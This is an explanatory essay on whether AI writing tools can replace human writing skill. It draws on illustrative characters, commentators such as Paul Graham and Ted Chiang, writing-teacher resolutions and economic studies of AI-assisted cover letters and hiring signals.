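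People use writing skill to get a message across, to work out what they think, to judge whether a text is any good, and to show others that they are able or willing to make an effort. A model could replace the skill for some of these uses but not others.

### The case for letting AI do it

Most writing at work is routine, and few people enjoy it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), technology leaders argue that writing is already the most common use of AI at work, and some see keeping AI out of the classroom as educational malpractice.

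A teacher made a more sympathetic version of the case in a Boston Globe op-ed. The teacher loves teaching every step of writing an essay, but thinks long assignments may no longer be the best use of time because AI often writes the first draft of long documents at work. Teaching essay structure also takes time away from subjects like history or statistics. Josh Bernoff quotes and disputes the op-ed in *Could AI replace the teaching of writing?*, arguing that AI can replace drudgery but not writing as an exercise in thinking.

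People usually compare AI writing tools to calculators, which took over long division without replacing mathematics. The comparison works well when a writer has decided what to say and wants help with spelling or grammar. It works less well when a writer gives a model a one-line request for an essay, because that leaves the argument to the model, while a calculator only does the sum its user has chosen.

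The case is strongest for people who have been kept out by their written English. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 jobseekers on an online labour platform, most of whom had a first language other than English. Employers hired more of those who got software that suggested corrections to their résumés, and were no less satisfied with their work. Mistakes in English had probably made it harder for employers to recognise good workers. The jobseekers didn't have to improve their English to benefit. The software predated ChatGPT and could only suggest changes to what people had written, whereas a language model can write the whole text from notes in another language. People with dyslexia could benefit similarly, though the experiment didn't test that.

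Some people have always had help with their writing. The investor and essayist Paul Graham notes in *Writes and Write-Nots* (2024) that John F. Kennedy could pay someone to write for him. AI now gives similar help to people who have a phone but could never afford to hire a writer.

### Getting a message across

Suppose Marta, one of the retired swimmers in Owen's town, grew up speaking Polish. She tells a model in Polish that she swims at seven every morning, that it keeps her hip moving, and that she can't drive to another pool. The model turns this into a clear English letter to the councillor. Everything he needs to know comes from her. She might learn some English by writing the letter herself, but her goal is to save the pool.

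A model can replace most of the skill for this purpose, as long as the person knows what they want to say and can check that it is in the text. If Marta forgets to mention her hip, the model has no information about it, although it might generate a question about why she swims.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, argues that writing deserves a reader's attention only if the writer put effort into it. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a notice that the pool will close on Monday deserves attention however little effort went into it. Chiang does concede that some text simply needs to exist, for example to satisfy a bureaucratic requirement, and he doesn't blame people for automating it. The worry is that such requirements will grow. One person will have a model expand a bulleted list into a document, and the recipient will have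 another model condense it back into a list, when both would have been better off if the first person had just sent the list.

Chiang is more convincing about personal messages. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran a commercial in which a father used its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Google withdrew the commercial after a backlash. Chiang admits that the girl's own letter would probably have looked like countless others. But an athlete who gets a child's letter wants to know that the child meant it, and better sentences don't help with that.

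### Working out what one thinks

Graham argues that writing well requires clear thinking, which is hard, so many people would avoid it if they could. Until recently most of them couldn't, because prestigious jobs require a lot of writing. AI has removed that pressure, and Graham predicts that in a couple of decades there will be good writers and people who can't write, with almost nobody in between. He compares this to physical strength, which most people once got from their work and now get only if they choose to exercise. The loss of most blacksmiths did little harm, but he thinks the loss of writing skill would be serious, because people can do a certain kind of thinking only by writing, and those who can't write would lose that too.

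That last step goes too far, because even if some thinking requires writing, people who can't write can still do the rest. Architects think by sketching, and many people find out what they believe by arguing with a friend. Owen could argue with a model by asking it for the best objection to closing the pool in winter, answering the objection, and asking what is wrong with his answer. He would still have to put his reasons into words, so he would keep some of the benefit of writing. But in conversation he could easily drop a point without settling it, or the model might settle it for him. Writing about a subject is still a useful way to think about it, and the experiments on writing to learn show a modest benefit.

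Graham's evidence that many people can't write is also thin. It consists largely of cases in which eminent professors plagiarised mundane passages that any half-decent writer could have produced. Some of them may have been able to write well but plagiarised because they were in a hurry.

In an earlier essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) argues more precisely that writers who start from a model's draft lose the dissatisfaction that guides revision. In his account, a person's first draft is an original idea expressed badly, and the writer's sense of how far it falls short of what they want to say shows them what to change. Writers don't get that sense from a model's draft, which expresses an unoriginal idea clearly.

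I think this is true of Owen but less true of Ruth, the columnist. If she has been to the pool and knows what she wants to say about it, a model's draft can dissatisfy her as much as one she wrote herself. Owen has no opinion yet, so he has nothing to compare the draft with, and it will probably seem fine to him.

Chiang also argues that students need to write unoriginal essays to learn to write original ones. This argument doesn't depend on how good the models are, so improvements since his 2023 essay don't weaken it. He based his assessment of the models partly on GPT-3, which usually failed to add two five-digit numbers.

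In the 2024 essay, Chiang compares using ChatGPT for coursework to taking a forklift into the weight room. Teachers set essays to strengthen students' thinking. Chiang cites the linguist Emily Bender's point that they don't do it because the world needs more essays. No More Marking's *What is the point of learning to write* gives the same answer to students who see an assignment as something to finish efficiently. It compares their work to running a marathon rather than sending a message, because the benefit comes from doing it.

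These analogies explain why an excellent text can be useless to its writer. They also depend on essays building a general ability, as lifting weights builds strength, and the evidence for that is weaker. Experiments on writing to learn mostly measured whether pupils knew more about the subject they had written about. Writing also differs from lifting weights in that people can improve by looking at the result, as people did who only looked at an AI-revised cover letter and wrote better ones afterwards.

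*Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies* (Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre, 2024), a guide by three writing teachers at two American universities, sets out ten premises for refusing generative AI. In a passage that Guhlin (2024) highlights in *A Principled Stand Against #AI #EduSky*, a scholar named Vee accepts that models will produce good writing but insists that they "will not produce challenging, thoughtful, innovative humans". Guhlin found the guide as a whole unconvincing but remembered that line.

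In March 2026, members of the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), a US organisation of college writing teachers, affirmed the right of students and teachers to refuse to use generative AI in the writing classroom (CCCC, *2026 Resolutions*, 2026). They didn't call for a ban. They want teachers to offer alternatives to students who refuse, and not to police or punish those who use AI.

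Many of the objections to AI in the CCCC resolution have little to do with whether it teaches people to write. CCCC objects to AI companies' power over education, the treatment of low-paid workers, the environmental cost, and the pressure on everyone to write the same kind of English. Someone who accepts these objections could refuse AI even if it made students better writers. CCCC also cites studies of learning loss among developing writers, but the evidence is more mixed than the resolution suggests.

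Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* argues that resistance is neither realistic nor sustainable when nearly all students use AI, and that teachers should guide them to use it critically. This is a good argument against ignoring AI but a weaker one against letting people refuse to use it, since a student can learn how models go wrong without using one for every essay.

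### Judging whether a text is good

Someone still has to decide whether the model's text is good enough to send. Every's *Writing as a Way of Thinking* (2024), a response to Graham, suggests that managers may offer the best clue to how AI will affect writing. Managers are responsible for many documents they didn't write. They decide what a report is for, notice when it doesn't answer the question, and send it back. Perhaps people who write with AI will need these skills more than the ability to write a paragraph.

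But many managers used to write the reports themselves, and it is unclear how well someone could do the job without that experience. Marta needs no writing skill to see whether a letter describes her hip correctly. It is harder to notice that the letter answers an objection the councillor never made, or that its best point is in the last line. The programmers who learned with AI had the most trouble with finding faults, and writers might too.

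A person can also fail to judge a text because they have barely read it. Leddy (2025) mentions a student, quoted by the journalist Hua Hsu, who had Claude write two papers and couldn't say what either argued. Hsu suggests that students with AI may simply be reaching their destinations faster, like drivers with satnav. Leddy replies that they are only faster at producing something to hand in, and may not recognise where they have ended up.

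People can ask a model to judge the text instead, but its judgement may favour its own kind of writing. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had ChatGPT mark cover letters without telling it which ones it had helped write. It consistently gave those letters higher marks. Some of those letters were better, but the researchers compared its marks with recruiters' and concluded that it was biased.

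No More Marking's *Education isn't working* argues that using AI a lot in class would leave students less able to thrive in jobs that use AI. This is plausible if those jobs are mostly about catching a model's mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to follow students into work, or at least compare how well students taught to write by different methods correct a model's drafts.

### Showing ability and effort

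An employer can learn more from a cover letter than what it says. Suppose a keen, capable applicant can write a good one in half an hour, while someone unsuited to the job would need all day. The second person probably won't bother, so a good letter is evidence that the applicant suits the job. Economists call this a signal, and it works only while good letters take weaker applicants more effort. Now that a model can write a tailored letter from a CV and a job description, anyone can produce a good one with very little effort.

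Tilburg economists Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that AI improved cover letters but barely affected applicants' chances of an interview. They gave 137 students an hour to write to one of four large companies, and let some of them use the free version of ChatGPT available in spring 2024. Two recruiters from the company then rated each application without knowing who had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised the letters' overall quality by 0.22 SD, and the weakest letters gained most. It cut the rate of language errors by 39% but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The part about motivation didn't reliably improve, although students often asked ChatGPT for help with it.

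The finding about interviews is less firm than it sounds. Recruiters rated how likely they were to invite each applicant on a five-point scale, and the researchers' estimate converts to odds like this:

odds with ChatGPT ÷ odds without it = *e*^0.249 ≈ 1.28

The odds of a higher rating were 28% higher with ChatGPT, but the plausible range runs from 27% lower to more than double. The experiment was too small to show that ChatGPT made no difference. It also used a model that is now several generations old.

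A second experiment, with 401 recruiters, suggests that good writing still counts when readers know who wrote it. The recruiters were no better than chance at telling which letters involved AI. But when the researchers told them which ones did, they rated high-quality letters more favourably if the applicant had written them without AI, and were more likely to want to interview those applicants.

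Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a real market, using 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they fitted the job. Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much of a price cut would improve an applicant's chances as much as a better-tailored proposal:

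value of one point = effect of one point on being hired ÷ effect of a $1 price cut

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of one extra point | About $9 | About $3 |
| Value of one extra standard deviation | $26 | $15 |

(The value of a standard deviation fell less because the scores had become more spread out.)

However, before ChatGPT, employers placed no detectable value on a group of features that included clear English and a professional tone. They valued signs that the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The average applicant spent about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal, but those who spent longer tended to write more closely tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI writing tool,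 the most closely tailored tended to be those that had taken the least time. So AI mainly damaged a signal of effort, and the study provides less evidence on whether employers can still recognise a good writer.

To estimate the effect of losing this signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because able workers tend to charge more and could no longer show why. The combined loss to workers and employers was only about 1%. Real employers haven't lost the signal completely, since they still paid something for tailoring in 2024.

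Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform in the months after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and an employer's reply weakened by 52%, while the link between an applicant's reputation score and a reply grew by 22%. Overall hiring, wages and job completion didn't detectably change. Most applicants sent the tool's letter with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, which could mean that human revision still helps, but people may also edit most carefully when a job suits them.

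*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can either increase or reduce the mistakes evaluators make when judging applicants. For instance, if the best applicants also benefit most from AI, their letters could stand out more than before.

### How schools have responded

Teachers have a similar problem to employers, because an essay written at home no longer shows what the student can do. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a growing number of teachers have returned to handwriting, blue books (booklets for exam answers) and supervised essays in class. These methods test unaided writing, but usually only what a student can produce in an hour or two. They leave little time for research or for changing one's mind, so a student like Owen might never get as far as the heating bills. They are also hard on students with dyslexia and those writing in a second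 language.

An oral exam, in which students explain and defend their essays, can show whether they understand the argument but not whether they could have written it. A confident talker may also do better than a careful writer, and the exams take a lot of teachers' time.

Some teachers ask for drafts with a recorded history so they can see how the text developed. A student can get around this by slowly retyping a model's essay. The MLA-CCCC Task Force, a group from two organisations of language and writing teachers, advises in *Generative AI and Policy Development* that tools that detect AI or verify authorship be used cautiously, if at all. It favours teaching students to think critically about AI over blanket restrictions.

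Other courses permit AI for some purposes, such as brainstorming or help with revision. SGSSS's *Position Statement*, from a Scottish graduate school for social scientists, explains why these limits are hard to keep. When a student asks a model to help brainstorm an essay, it will probably tell them what to write about and may then offer a full draft. If they ask for help with revising, it will probably return a revised text. To follow the rules, students have to keep turning down help they didn't ask for.

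Very little is known about how this affects learning. No published trial appears to have assigned some classes to a year of supervised writing and others to a year of permitted AI use, then compared how well students wrote alone. The computing course that required students to write a first draft themselves came fairly close, but only the essays they finished with AI were marked. Supervised exams might help indirectly. If Owen knows he will have to write alone in June, he has a reason to practise in October, which restores some of the pressure that Graham thinks has gone. But he might also prepare by just memorising an introduction that fits any question.

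### Who loses if only some people learn

Graham writes that there will still be smart people, "but only those who choose to be". For a fourteen-year-old, this isn't entirely a choice. A pupil whose teacher has time to discuss drafts, or whose parents insist on drafts, is more likely to learn to write than one whose school accepts a tidy essay from a model. Their homework might look equally good for years, so nobody would have much reason to notice the difference in skill.

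Newcomers to the job market may also lose out, because employers who learn less from letters look more at work history, which first-time applicants don't have. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the Tilburg economists, told SUFE that less skilled candidates may end up in jobs that are too demanding, while stronger candidates get pushed into jobs that suit them less well.

People also need writing outside work. CCCC points out that they use it to get access to resources and take part in civic life. Suppose the council promised Marta that the pool would stay open, but a model writes in her letter only that she hoped it would. If her English isn't good enough for her to notice the difference, she may lose her best argument without knowing it. But she would be even worse off if the council accepted only letters written without AI, because she might not be able to send one at all.
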